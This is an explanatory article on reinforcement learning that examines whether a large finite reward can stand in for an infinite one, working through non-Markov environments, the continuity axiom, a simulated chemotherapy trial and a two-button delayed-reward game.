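# Can a large finite reward stand in for an infinite one? Delayed rewards and non-Markov environments

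## Rewards, learning agents and infinite values

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave from rewards. In each round, the agent takes an action, and its environment (such as a game, a robot's surroundings, or a patient in a treatment model) returns an observation and a reward, which is a single number. Over many rounds, the agent changes its policy to collect more reward. The policy is its rule for choosing an action based on what it has seen.

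Designers usually choose the rewards, and they may consider one outcome infinitely better or worse than all the others. The standard methods accept only finite numbers, so designers commonly use a very large one, say a million, and hope that the agent behaves as the infinite reward would have required. This sometimes works, but whether it does depends a good deal on when the rewards arrive.

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, illustrates the basic exchange between agent and environment with an agent in "state 65", where it has four possible actions. It takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 units and lands in state 15. Its next action brings a reward of −4 units and returns it to state 65, where action 2 now brings 5 units and leads to a different state. The same action in the same state can have different results because chance plays a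 part. Nobody tells the agent which action would have been best in the long run, so it has to find out by trying.

### Histories and the Markov property

The agent's history is the record of every action, observation and reward up to the current step t. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes it as a₁, o₁, r₁, …, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ.

How much of this record does an agent need? In a Markov environment, very little: the current observation, together with the action, fixes the chances of what comes next, and earlier history adds nothing. If s stands for the situation the agent sees and a for its action, the condition is

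P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ).

The left side is the probability of the next state given only the current state and action. The right side is the same probability given everything since the start. The two are equal, so remembering more would not improve the forecast. The reward must also depend only on the current state and action. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard model that meets both conditions, the Markov decision process.

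In a simple example, an agent can see a lamp beside a button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 1 when the lamp is green and 0 when it is dark. After each press, a fair coin flip decides whether the lamp will be green next time. This environment is Markov because the agent can learn all there is to know about its next press by looking at the lamp, and remembering earlier presses would add nothing.

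If we remove the lamp and make the button pay 3 on every third press and 0 otherwise, the agent sees the same blank panel each time. Right after a payment, it knows the next press will pay nothing. After a zero, it can't tell from that reward alone whether the next press will pay, because the press pays only if that zero was the second in a row. This environment is non-Markov because what happens next depends partly on earlier history that the current observation doesn't show.

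The machine keeps a hidden count from one to three, which, together with a press, determines what happens next. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* explains that an environment's own state has the Markov property, but that this state is usually hidden from the agent, and the observations the agent receives need not have the property. "Non-Markov" therefore describes the environment as the agent sees it.

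Non-Markov environments are common. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot whose user types "yes", which makes sense only given the earlier conversation. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) treats the Markov model as an approximation that researchers impose on most real situations.

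In principle, an agent with a perfect memory loses nothing here. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the history in general reinforcement learning is a sufficient statistic about the past (a summary that leaves out nothing relevant), and no simpler one exists. But the number of possible histories grows quickly. With two buttons and a blank panel, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of presses after 20 rounds. Kar and colleagues consider it practically impossible to use unrestricted history-dependent policies over an indefinite run, so they have the agent keep a compact running summary instead.

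Many familiar algorithms keep no such summary. Q-learning, for instance, stores an estimate for each pair of state and action. The estimate is of the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action in that state and acts as well as it can afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach the best policy if the agent tries every pair infinitely often, but *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) points out that this guarantee holds only when transitions and rewards are Markov. With the button that gives a reward every third time, an agent that uses only the blank panel as its state has a single estimate for "press", which mixes two presses that give nothing with one that gives a reward.

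### Three ways to score a stream of rewards

"More reward" is ambiguous when rewards arrive over time. A reward of 3 on the third press could be better or worse than a reward of 1 on the first, depending on the scoring rule. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the three scoring rules used in most of the field's work.

- **Total up to a given step.** Add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and ignore whatever comes later.
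- **Discounted sum.** Multiply a reward's value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step of delay, and add up the results: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The first press counts in full, so a reward on the n-th press carries the weight γⁿ⁻¹.
- **Long-run average.** Divide the total over the first h steps by h, and see what value this approaches as h grows without limit.

Kaelbling and colleagues mention that the discount factor can be interpreted as an interest rate, the probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick that keeps an infinite sum finite. The interpretation makes little difference to the arithmetic, but it affects whether a designer has a good reason to discount.

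The button that gives a reward on every third press produces the stream 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3 and so on. The total over six presses is 6, and the long-run average is 1 per press. With γ = 0.9, the first reward is worth 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 and each later reward is worth 0.729 times the one before, so the endless stream is worth 2.43 / (1 − 0.729), or about 8.97. For comparison, suppose a second button gives 0.9 on every press.

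| Scoring rule | Pays 3 on every third press | Pays 0.9 on every press |
|---|---|---|
| Total over six presses | 6 | 5.4 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | about 8.97 | 9 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 0.9 |

Two of the rules rank the button with the waits higher, while the discounted sum ranks the steady button slightly higher. Even the first rule's result is sensitive to where it stops, since the steady button leads 4.5 to 3 after five presses.

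Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point with a larger example, a single choice among three actions whose ranking changes even though the rewards stay fixed. Each action leads to a steady reward after a delay. The published figures fit rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step that begin after two, five and six steps with no reward. Over a horizon of five steps, the total rewards are 6, 0 and 0, so the first action is best. With γ = 0.9, the discounted sums are 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is narrowly best. With γ = 0.2, the first has the largest discounted sum. The third has the highest long-run average reward.

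A finite opening stretch of rewards doesn't affect the long-run average, so a single reward of 1,000,000 followed by zeros forever has an average of exactly 0. Chen and colleagues scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which limits any policy's discounted sum to at most 1/(1 − γ). This limit is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. They call it the effective horizon because it reflects how far ahead rewards still carry noticeable weight.

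### What it means to call a reward infinite

An infinite reward, written ω, is a single reward larger than any finite sum of ordinary rewards. It differs from the more familiar endless stream of ordinary rewards. An agent that collects a reward of 1 per press forever also has no finite total (if later presses aren't discounted), but at every moment it has collected only a finite amount, which is less than ω.

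People sometimes value things in this way, or say they do. *The Archimedean trap* (Alexander, 2020) cites John Stuart Mill, who held that some pleasures are so superior to others that people who know both would not give up the higher for any quantity of the lower. If Mill is right, no finite exchange rate between the two kinds of pleasure is correct.

The real numbers cannot contain such a gap because they have the Archimedean property, which means that any positive amount, added to itself enough times, exceeds any other amount. In symbols, for every real r > 0 and every real y there is a whole number n with nr > y. For example, if r is 0.1 and y is 1,000,000, then n = 10,000,001 is large enough, since 10,000,001 × 0.1 = 1,000,000.1.

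To prove this, suppose that no multiple of 0.1 (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on) exceeded some number y. The multiples would then have a ceiling, and any collection of real numbers with a ceiling has a lowest one, z. Since z − 0.1 is below the lowest ceiling, some multiple must be above z − 0.1. But then the next multiple, 0.1 further up, is above z, which contradicts z being a ceiling. The same argument works with any positive r in place of 0.1, however small. If y is bigger, it just takes more of the small amounts to exceed it.

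Adding ω to the rewards destroys this property, since no number of payments of 0.1 ever adds up to ω. It also breaks common assumptions in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues can scale every reward into the range from 0 to 1 without loss of generality because their rewards are finite. If the largest reward is 1,000,000, an ordinary reward of 1 shrinks to 0.000001, which is still positive. If the largest reward is ω, no positive real number is small enough to represent the scaled reward of 1. Kar and colleagues also assume a finite bound on the size of rewards, which they use with discounting to show that the discounted sum exists.

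Using the "infinity" that many programming languages provide doesn't help either. Under the usual rules, infinity plus 1 is still infinity, and so is infinity multiplied by a discount factor of 0.9 or a probability of one in a million. An agent scoring its options this way would give the same value to an infinite reward now and one a century away, or to a near-certain disaster and a remote one. Q-learning has a further problem because it corrects an old estimate by a fraction of the difference between that estimate and the new evidence, and when both are infinite the difference is undefined.

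### Where the question comes from

Practitioners ran into this problem before theorists took it up. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) lists infinite rewards among four problems that make rewards hard to design. Some applications contain an event that must be avoided no matter what, such as the death of a patient in a learned cancer treatment. According to the survey, an infinitely negative reward breaks the classic algorithms, so designers have to select arbitrary finite values instead. The survey gives no rule for choosing these values and focuses on methods that avoid numerical rewards and learn from comparisons between courses of behaviour.

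Alexander quotes this passage in a wider argument. Traditional reinforcement learning uses real-valued rewards, and real numbers have the Archimedean property, but he argues that some tasks have outcomes whose values lack it. He concludes that traditional reinforcement learning probably will not lead to artificial general intelligence, since a generally intelligent agent should at least be able to attempt such tasks. This claim is much broader than the question of whether a large finite reward can stand in for an infinite one, and a reader can doubt the claim and still want that question answered.

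Alexander raises the objection that it doesn't matter whether a button gives infinite pleasure or only a million units of it, because either way the agent will learn to prefer it to a button that gives 0.1 units. He replies that this reasoning fails in non-Markov environments, and he supports the reply with a game of two buttons in which one button's rewards come after longer and longer waits.

The critic's example and Alexander's game place different demands on M, the finite number that replaces the infinite reward. In the critic's example, the agent compares one reward with another, and a million is plainly more than 0.1. In Alexander's game, the agent gives up a growing number of small rewards while it waits for a large one. The game also hides something from the agent, as does the button that gives a reward every third time. If the agent chooses badly, M may be too small for the wait,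 or the agent may be unable to tell how long the wait is.

A finite reward M can stand in for the infinite reward ω in a single choice if it ranks the options as ω would. When rewards are spread over time, the same M has to work for the whole run. The Archimedean property alone does not determine whether it can. It guarantees that enough ordinary rewards outweigh any M, but whether an agent ever faces that trade-off depends on how many ordinary rewards it must forgo while it waits and on the rule it uses to score the result.

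## Choices made once: two buttons and a surgeon

Alexander's imagined critic has picked a case in which the finite number works. An agent that presses only once should prefer the first button to the one that gives 0.1, whether the first gives ω or a million. Any number above 0.1 would do, because a single choice between two sure rewards depends only on which is larger.

A finite reward M can still easily replace ω when there are more buttons, as long as the ordinary rewards have a ceiling. If one button gives ω and a thousand others give at most 50, then M = 51 is enough to rank the ω button first. But suppose there is an ordinary button for every whole number, and button k gives k units. Then button 1,000,001 gives more than M = 1,000,000, and for any larger M, a later button gives more. Few real tasks offer endless options like this. Much more often, the agent can't be sure of getting what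 it chose.

### A small chance of the large reward

Suppose the first button gives the large reward with probability p and nothing otherwise, while the second always gives a reward of 1. An agent that maximises expected reward multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds up the results. If the large reward is a finite number M, the first button's expected reward is pM, so the agent prefers it only if pM is more than 1. For M = 1,000,000, p must be greater than one in a million.

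| Chance of the large reward | Expected reward with M = 1,000,000 | Choice with M | Choice with ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | the gamble | the gamble |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | a tie | the gamble |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.1 | the sure 1 | the gamble |
| 0 | 0 | the sure 1 | the sure 1 |

With ω, the gamble is worth more than the sure reward at every positive chance. Suppose a one-in-ten-million chance of ω were worth no more than 1. Ten million such gambles would then be worth no more than 10,000,000. But ten million times a ten-millionth of ω is ω, which is larger than 10,000,000. The same argument works for any positive p. An agent that weighs a truly infinite reward by its probability will therefore give up a sure reward for even so slim a chance, though one may well doubt that it should.

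A larger M lowers the threshold without removing it. With M = 1,000,000,000,000, the agent ignores chances below one in a trillion. For any M, there is a gamble where an agent using M would choose differently from one using ω.

This matters to a designer only if the agent will face such a gamble. If the chances in a task never fall below some known p and the ordinary rewards never exceed r, any M above r/p makes the agent choose correctly between a gamble and a sure reward. With r = 1 and chances no smaller than one in 10,000, an M just above 10,000 is enough.

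Choosing a large enough M is harder when both options carry a chance of the large reward, because the choice then depends on the difference between the two chances, which can be tiny even if both are large. Suppose button A pays the large reward with probability 0.5000001 and otherwise nothing, while button B pays it with probability 0.5 and otherwise pays 1. An agent that values the large reward at ω picks A, which has the slightly better chance of ω. With M = 1,000,000 in place of ω, A is worth 500,000.1 and B is worth 500,000.5, so the agent picks B. The agent picks A only if M is above 5,000,000.

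### The continuity axiom

The table has a break-even point in its column for M, at one in a million, and none in its column for ω. Decision theorists have an axiom about exactly this. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, describe the continuity axiom as a demand for a break-even point. If A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then there must be some probability p for which

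pA + (1 − p)C ~ B,

where the left side is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and ~ means "exactly as good as".

Let A be the large reward, B a sure 1 and C nothing. The gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If A is worth M, the gamble is exactly as good as B when p is 1/M. If A is worth ω, the gamble is better than B at every positive p and worse when p is 0. No p makes the agent indifferent between the two, so its preferences violate the axiom.

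Continuity is one of four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern placed on rational preferences in the 1940s. An agent that wants ω above all else can satisfy the other three. Completeness requires the agent to be able to compare any two gambles, even if it finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. In Bowling and colleagues' example of independence, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

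Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet all four conditions if and only if outcomes can be assigned real numbers so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. The calculation with pM showed that each M fails on some gamble. Their theorem also shows that rescoring the ordinary rewards can't solve the problem. For example, shrinking the ordinary reward from 1 to 0.001 while keeping M at 1,000,000 only moves the threshold to one in a billion.

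### Two numbers in place of one

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what preferences look like when they meet the first three conditions but not continuity. According to his theorem, as restated in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if each outcome can be given a list of real numbers such that the agent ranks gambles by comparing their expected lists lexicographically. This means the agent compares the first entries, and moves to the next only if those are equal. If one entry per list is enough, the preferences are continuous and the ordinary theory applies.

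Lists with two entries are enough for the two buttons. The reward ω has the list (1, 0), an ordinary reward of 1 has (0, 1), and no reward has (0, 0). A one-in-ten-million chance of ω then has the expected list (0.0000001, 0). Its first entry is larger than that of a sure 1, so the agent chooses the gamble. It would also choose the gamble over a sure million ordinary units, whose list is (0, 1,000,000). If two buttons offer the same chance of ω, the second entry breaks the tie, so ordinary rewards can still affect the choice.

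Shakerinava and colleagues recall that no single numerical score can represent such a two-entry order, even if the score isn't an expected value. The usual proof uses two gambles for each chance x strictly between 0 and 1. Both pay ω with probability x; otherwise, one pays 1 and the other pays 0. The agent prefers the one that pays 1, so its score must be higher, which leaves a gap between the two scores on the number line. Both gambles with a larger x must score higher than both with a smaller x, so the gaps for different values of x never overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so there would have to be a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 1. This is impossible because all the fractions can be listed in a sequence, but the real numbers between 0 and 1 can't.

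The proof needs gambles at every possible x. If the list of gambles is finite, there are always enough fractions, which agrees with the earlier finding that a large enough M exists whenever the designer knows the list. Shakerinava and colleagues make a similar concession about their own theory, writing that when the environment is known and fixed, it may be possible to design a simpler single-number reward that is good enough for a specific task.

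Their main interest is in an outcome that is infinitely bad. They write it o† and describe it with an axiom called Safety First. For any two gambles p and q that can't lead to o†, and any positive probability ε however small,

εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q,

where ≺ means "is worse than". Adding the slightest risk of disaster to the best safe gamble makes it worse than the worst safe gamble. This breaks continuity in the same way as ω does, only from below. If p is better than q, then mixing p with any chance of o† drops it below q at once, and no mixture is exactly as good as q.

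Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lists of two numbers always suffice if Safety First holds and continuity holds among the safe gambles. The disaster gets (−1, 0), and a safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility. The agent therefore compares gambles by their probability of disaster first, and by ordinary utility only when those probabilities are equal.

For example, one treatment might carry a 1% risk of death and a benefit of 100 if the patient lives, and another a 2% risk and a benefit of 1,000. Their expected lists are (−0.01, 99) and (−0.02, 980), so the agent chooses the first. If a designer instead gives death a finite score of −D, the first treatment scores 99 − 0.01D and the second 980 − 0.02D, so the first wins only if D is more than 88,100. A D of 1,000,000 is large enough here, but if the two risks differed by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the threshold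 would be about a hundred times higher and 1,000,000 would be too small.

Shakerinava and colleagues say that such preferences fit only where the designer refuses any trade between the two objectives, and that these cases may be less common in practice. Few hospitals would refuse a treatment that greatly helps every patient just because it raises the risk of death by one in a billion. A designer who would accept that treatment has a break-even point, so a finite penalty is the correct one for this designer, not a substitute for an infinite one.

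### Continuity and the reward hypothesis

These axioms also bear on a claim at the root of reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis. The hypothesis is that anything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single-number reward. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference between gambles over finite histories. They show that a reward that depends only on the agent's latest observation and action can represent the goal if and only if the preference satisfies the four axioms and a fifth one about time.

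The fifth axiom requires that putting the same step before two different histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a fixed factor between 0 and 1. This factor acts as the discount factor for that step. If only the first four axioms hold, the designer can still define a real-valued reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. Calculating this reward may require the agent or the designer to remember the whole history, because the reward may depend on all of it.

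Memory can therefore make up for a failure of the fifth axiom, but not for a failure of continuity. Even if an agent remembers every press, no finite reward matches ω on all gambles. Infinite values and non-Markov environments are thus separate problems, and the critic's two-button example with chance added has only the first.

### A surgeon with endlessly many bad options

Alexander's second challenge to finite rewards does not involve chance. He imagines a robotic surgeon that could carry out bad procedures, each significantly worse than the one before it, but all significantly better than killing the patient. He claims that we cannot use real-valued rewards to punish each procedure significantly more harshly than the previous one and killing significantly more harshly than all of them.

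The argument depends on what "significantly" means, so he defines it. For a fixed margin r greater than 0, a real number x is significantly less than y if x ≤ y − r. With r = 1, 3 is significantly less than 4 but not than 3.5. His Lemma 2 is that if x₀, x₁, x₂, … is an infinite sequence of real numbers, each significantly less than the next, then every real number y is significantly less than some member of the sequence.

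The proof is quick if one starts from the Archimedean property.

1. Each step of the sequence adds at least r, so after i steps xᵢ is at least x₀ + ir.
2. By the Archimedean property, there is some i for which ir is more than y + r − x₀.
3. For that i, xᵢ is more than y + r, so y is significantly less than xᵢ.

Alexander instead proves the lemma directly, using the least upper bound argument, and then derives the Archimedean property from it by setting xᵢ = ir. He restates the property using only comparisons because the usual version involves adding an amount to itself, and adding a botched operation to itself has no clear meaning.

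This lets him apply the idea to things that aren't numbers. He calls a collection with a "significantly less than" relation Archimedean if, for every endless rising sequence in it, every member of the collection is significantly less than some member of the sequence. The surgeon's outcomes, ordered by how harmful they are, fail this condition because the procedures form an endless rising sequence, and killing the patient is not significantly less harmful than any of them.

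He then defines when a function f that gives each thing a real number measures such a collection accurately. There must be one margin r for the whole collection such that x is significantly less than y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y) − r. No such function exists if the collection is non-Archimedean (his Proposition 5).

Suppose there were such a function f for the surgeon, giving each outcome a harm score. Each procedure's score would then be at least r higher than the previous one's. By the lemma, some procedure's score must exceed the score for killing the patient by at least r. Since f is accurate, killing the patient would be significantly less harmful than that procedure. This contradicts the description of the case, so f can't exist.

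Suppose the mildest procedure scores 0, each later one scores at least 1 less than the one before, and death scores −D. Then at most D procedures can score above death, at 0, −1, −2 and so on down to −(D − 1). If death scores −60, there is room for 60 grades of harm, and if it scores −1,000,000, there is room for a million. In either case, the next procedure after those has to score the same as death or lower.

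### Keeping the order without the margin

Proposition 5 depends on requiring the same margin everywhere. Without that requirement, real numbers can rank all the surgeon's options correctly. For example, death can score −60 and procedure i can score −60 × (1 − 1/2ⁱ). The first procedure then scores −30, the second −45, the third −52.5 and the tenth about −59.94. Every procedure scores below the one before it, and none reaches −60. An agent that chooses once, among sure outcomes, and knows the scores exactly would always choose correctly, so under these narrow conditions the critic's position holds for the surgeon too.

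The drawback is that any scores that keep such an order must level off, because a sequence that keeps rising below a ceiling approaches a limit. Alexander calls this a general law of diminishing returns. The differences eventually become too small to notice. In the example, the twentieth procedure scores only about 0.00006 better than killing the patient. A learning agent has to estimate these scores from experience, and an error in the fourth decimal place could make it treat the two as equal or rank them in the wrong order.

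The crowding causes more trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the agent can either perform the tenth procedure for certain, at −59.94, or attempt the first, at −30, with probability p of killing the patient. The attempt has an expected score of −30 − 30p, so the agent would prefer it as long as p is below about 0.998. Although the scores rank all the certain outcomes correctly, they would lead the agent to accept the patient's almost certain death to avoid a procedure that is, by assumption, significantly better than death. The designer can widen the gap between the tenth procedure and death, but only by leaving less room for the procedures after it.

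### A cancer trial with death at −60

Designers have had to choose such numbers. In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials*, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) used Q-learning to look for good chemotherapy schedules in a simulated trial. Wirth and colleagues' remark about the death of a patient refers to this work.

The simulation gave 1,000 virtual patients a random dose each month for six months. Doses ranged from 0 to 1, with a minimum of 0.5 in the first month. A higher dose shrank the tumour but increased toxicity, a measure of the drug's harm to the patient's general condition. Both a larger tumour and higher toxicity raised the risk of death. For each month, the learning program then estimated which dose would lead to the highest total score, given the patient's tumour size and toxicity.

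Zhao and colleagues gave death a score of −60 and a cure a bonus of 15. All the scores in the trial came from the five values 15, 5, 0, −5 and −60. The researchers explain the −60 by saying that survival is the main outcome of interest in most large trials, which is a reason for a heavy penalty but not for 60 specifically.

The learned policy was tested on 200 new virtual patients and compared with ten fixed doses from 0.1 to 1.0, each given to a separate group of 200. Some fixed doses did better on tumour size alone or on toxicity alone, but the learned policy had the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity after six months, and the highest probability of survival. One patient in the learned group received doses of 1.00, 0.74 and 1.00, was free of the tumour in the third month, and then received almost nothing, since further doses would only have added toxicity.

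So the finite penalty did not stop the program from finding a good policy, but it does imply a willingness to trade lives for other benefits. Suppose the choice in a single month is between a dose that scores 0 with no risk of death and a dose that either cures the patient, for 15 points, or kills them, for −60. If the risk of death is p, the second dose has the higher expected score when 15(1 − p) − 60p is above 0, which holds for any p below 20%. To lower that limit to one in a thousand, the designer would have to score death at −14,985, and an infinite penalty would lower it to zero.

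Over the whole trial, a penalty of −60 is weaker still. The program added up six monthly scores without discounting. Apart from survival, each month's score had one part for toxicity and one for the tumour. Neither could fall below −5, so the worst month that a patient could survive scored −10. Six such months add up to −60, the same as death in the first month with no scores afterwards. The simulated disease may never produce a run that bad, but the scoring alone does not make death worse than surviving one.

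Zhao and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how changing the scores, including the −60 penalty, would change the recommended treatments, and that the question deserved further study. Their good result is therefore evidence for one set of scores in one simulated disease, and doesn't show how much larger or smaller the penalty could have been.

### The same trial without a score for death

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, called the −60 "a rather arbitrary number" and counted four thresholds and eight scores that a designer would need to supply. (They also report that Zhao and colleagues had noticed that these choices strongly influenced the results, which is a stronger claim than Zhao and colleagues make in their own discussion.) They redid the problem without numerical rewards.

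Their program compares whole courses of treatment in pairs. If the patient survives one course and dies in the other, the first is better. If the patient dies in both, the program draws no conclusion. If the patient survives both, one course is better only if it does at least as well on both the highest toxicity during the six months and the tumour size at the end. A course with lower toxicity but a larger tumour is neither better nor worse, so nobody has to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

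They kept the disease model. In the first month, the tumour changes by 0.15 × toxicity − 1.2 × (dose − 0.5), and toxicity changes by 0.1 × tumour size + 1.2 × (dose − 0.5). A patient who starts with a tumour size of 1.05 and toxicity of 0.30 and receives the full dose of 1.0 ends the month with a tumour size of about 0.50 and toxicity of about 1.01. The death rate for the month is e^(tumour size + toxicity − 4), using the end-of-month values. This is about 0.082, or a risk of death of about 8%.

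The program chose among four doses (0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0) and trained on 1,000 simulated patients. To compare two doses for a patient in a given condition, it simulated ten pairs of courses of treatment and recorded a preference only if one dose won significantly more often. On 200 new patients, the resulting policy had a lower death rate than random dosing or any of the four fixed doses, and the differences were statistically significant. Fürnkranz and colleagues did not compare it with Zhao and colleagues' policy, so the results don't show whether dropping the −60 reduced deaths.

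Their method also doesn't quite treat death as infinitely bad. It puts survival first within each pair of courses, but then it counts wins. Suppose one dose carries a 1% risk of death and another a 2% risk, and the second is better on toxicity and tumour size whenever the patient survives. In ten pairs, there will usually be no deaths, and the second dose will win most of the comparisons. An agent that put the probability of death first would choose the dose with the 1% risk. The conflict is unlikely to be severe in this simulation, because the risk of death rises with toxicity and tumour size, so a dose that improves both will tend to be safer too.

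### Whether outcomes really have endless grades

The five score values in the cancer trial suggest an objection to the surgeon example, since doctors in practice distinguish only finitely many grades of harm. If a hospital recognises twelve, a designer can score them from 0 down to −11 and death at −12, so that any two outcomes differ by at least one point. Proposition 5 doesn't apply to a finite list, because the lemma requires an infinite sequence.

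Alexander acknowledges that readers may have a similar doubt about whether medical procedures are non-Archimedean, and says he used them only to make the point more intuitive. His fallback is a mathematical task in which an agent types out a theory (a set of axioms) and receives applause in proportion to the theory's strength, or a shower of tomatoes if the theory contradicts itself.

Here the endless grades are theories, ranked by what they can prove. The first, x₀, is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Adding an axiom that x₀ is consistent, meaning that it never leads to a contradiction, gives x₁. Adding an axiom that x₁ is consistent gives x₂, and so on. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so each theory proves something that the one before it can't. The theory y is Peano arithmetic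 plus an axiom that all the theories x₀, x₁, x₂, … taken together are consistent. It is significantly stronger, in Alexander's sense, than every theory in the sequence. By Proposition 5, no real-valued applause can measure these strengths accurately.

A critic can object that nobody could build the task because no computer program could judge the strength of arbitrary theories. Alexander replies by narrowing the task so that the agent must submit each theory with a proof in ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, that the theory is consistent. The strengths of the remaining theories still have the same endless structure.

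Alexander accepts the objection that the task is contrived but says this doesn't matter. The proof that no program can decide whether every other program will halt is valid even though it also relies on odd programs that nobody would otherwise write.

This is a fair reply if the claim is that some tasks have values that real numbers can't measure, since one example is enough to establish that. But the example gives a designer of surgical robots no reason to think that surgery is one of those tasks. The fixed margin matters as much here as it did for the surgeon, because shrinking steps of applause would still rank the theories of this sequence correctly, with y on top.

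The example also shows less about any single choice if the length of the text is capped. An agent that types at most N symbols on a keyboard with k keys can produce at most k + k² + … + kᴺ different texts. That number is huge but finite, so for every N, some finite scale has room for all the grades of strength in the sequence that the agent could reach, with a full margin between them, and for y above them. No single scale has room for every N, so a designer who fixes the scale first has to know the maximum number of symbols the agent will be allowed to type.

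## The red button and the blue button

The difficulties so far came from small probabilities and endless grades of outcome. Alexander's two-button game, which he calls "Delayed gratification" (Example 6 in his paper), has neither. Its only rewards are 0, 1 and ω, all of them certain, but the game also involves waiting.

The agent can press a red button or a blue one. Every press of red gives a reward of 1. The i-th press of blue gives ω if i is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) and 0 otherwise. Red presses don't affect i, so an agent can leave blue for a thousand presses of red and then resume the count where it left off.

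| Blue press that pays | Rewards from blue so far | Wait until the next one (n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 16 | 5 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

After blue press 2ʲ, the next reward comes on press 2ʲ⁺¹, which is 2ʲ presses away. Each wait therefore takes as many blue presses as the agent has already made.

Alexander describes no counter or display, so the agent can't see how far along the schedule it is. Presses 3 and 5 both give 0, but the press after the third gives ω and the press after the fifth gives nothing. Learning this schedule by trial and error adds separate problems, so it is easier to isolate the effect of replacing ω with a finite number by starting with a planner that knows the schedule and remembers every press.

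### When a planner leaves blue

Alexander replaces ω with M = 1,000,000 and argues that the agent will prefer red once a blue reward takes more than a million presses. He doesn't say on which press this happens, but it can be calculated from the rules.

A planner that adds up its rewards over a very long run without discounting gains from waiting n blue presses for a reward of M only if n is less than M, since n presses of red would bring in n. With M at one million, the planner keeps pressing blue after blue press 524,288, because the next reward is 524,288 presses away. After blue press 1,048,576, the next reward is 1,048,576 presses away, so the planner switches to red. The waits only get longer, so returning to blue is never worthwhile.

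By then the planner has collected 21 million from blue, about twenty times what red would have given. The decision to leave blue is close, because over the next wait blue would yield about 0.95 per press, compared with 1 for red. An M of 1,100,000 would have kept the planner on blue for one more reward.

At one press per second, the planner switches buttons after about 12 days. Until then, it presses the button it would always press under ω, so a designer who watched it for a week would see nothing wrong.

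A planner that maximizes the long-run average should leave blue eventually, but it has no reason to prefer one time over another. If it stays on blue forever, the average falls towards 0, because after 2ʲ presses it has collected only j + 1 rewards. If it switches to red, the average is 1, however many times it pressed blue first. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, Hutter (2006) regards this indifference to timing as a problem with the long-run average.

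### The cost of a wait with discounting

Most learning agents discount future rewards, which makes the switch happen earlier. Suppose the planner has just received a blue reward and the next one is n presses away.

1. The reward M arrives on the n-th press, where it carries the weight γⁿ⁻¹. It is worth γⁿ⁻¹M now.
2. Pressing red n times is worth 1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹, which equals (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).
3. From press n + 1 onwards, the planner can press red forever in both cases, so the rest cancels out.

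The wait is therefore worth it only if γⁿ⁻¹M is more than (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ). Dividing both sides by γⁿ⁻¹ gives

M > (γ/(1 − γ)) × (γ⁻ⁿ − 1).

The right side equals 1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾. This is the balance the planner would have by the n-th press if it could put each red reward into a savings account that grew by a factor of 1/γ per press, which is about 1% interest when γ = 0.99. M has to exceed this balance.

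With γ = 0.99 and M = 1,000,000, the condition holds for waits of up to 917 presses. The planner accepts the 512-press wait but refuses the 1,024-press wait, so it stops pressing blue after press 1,024. Other discount factors give other stopping points.

| Discount factor γ | Longest wait worth a million | Leaves blue after press | Rewards from blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 110 | 128 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 1,024 | 11 |
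| 0.999 | 6,906 | 8,192 | 14 |
| 0.9999 | 46,149 | 65,536 | 17 |
| no discounting | 999,999 | 1,048,576 | 21 |

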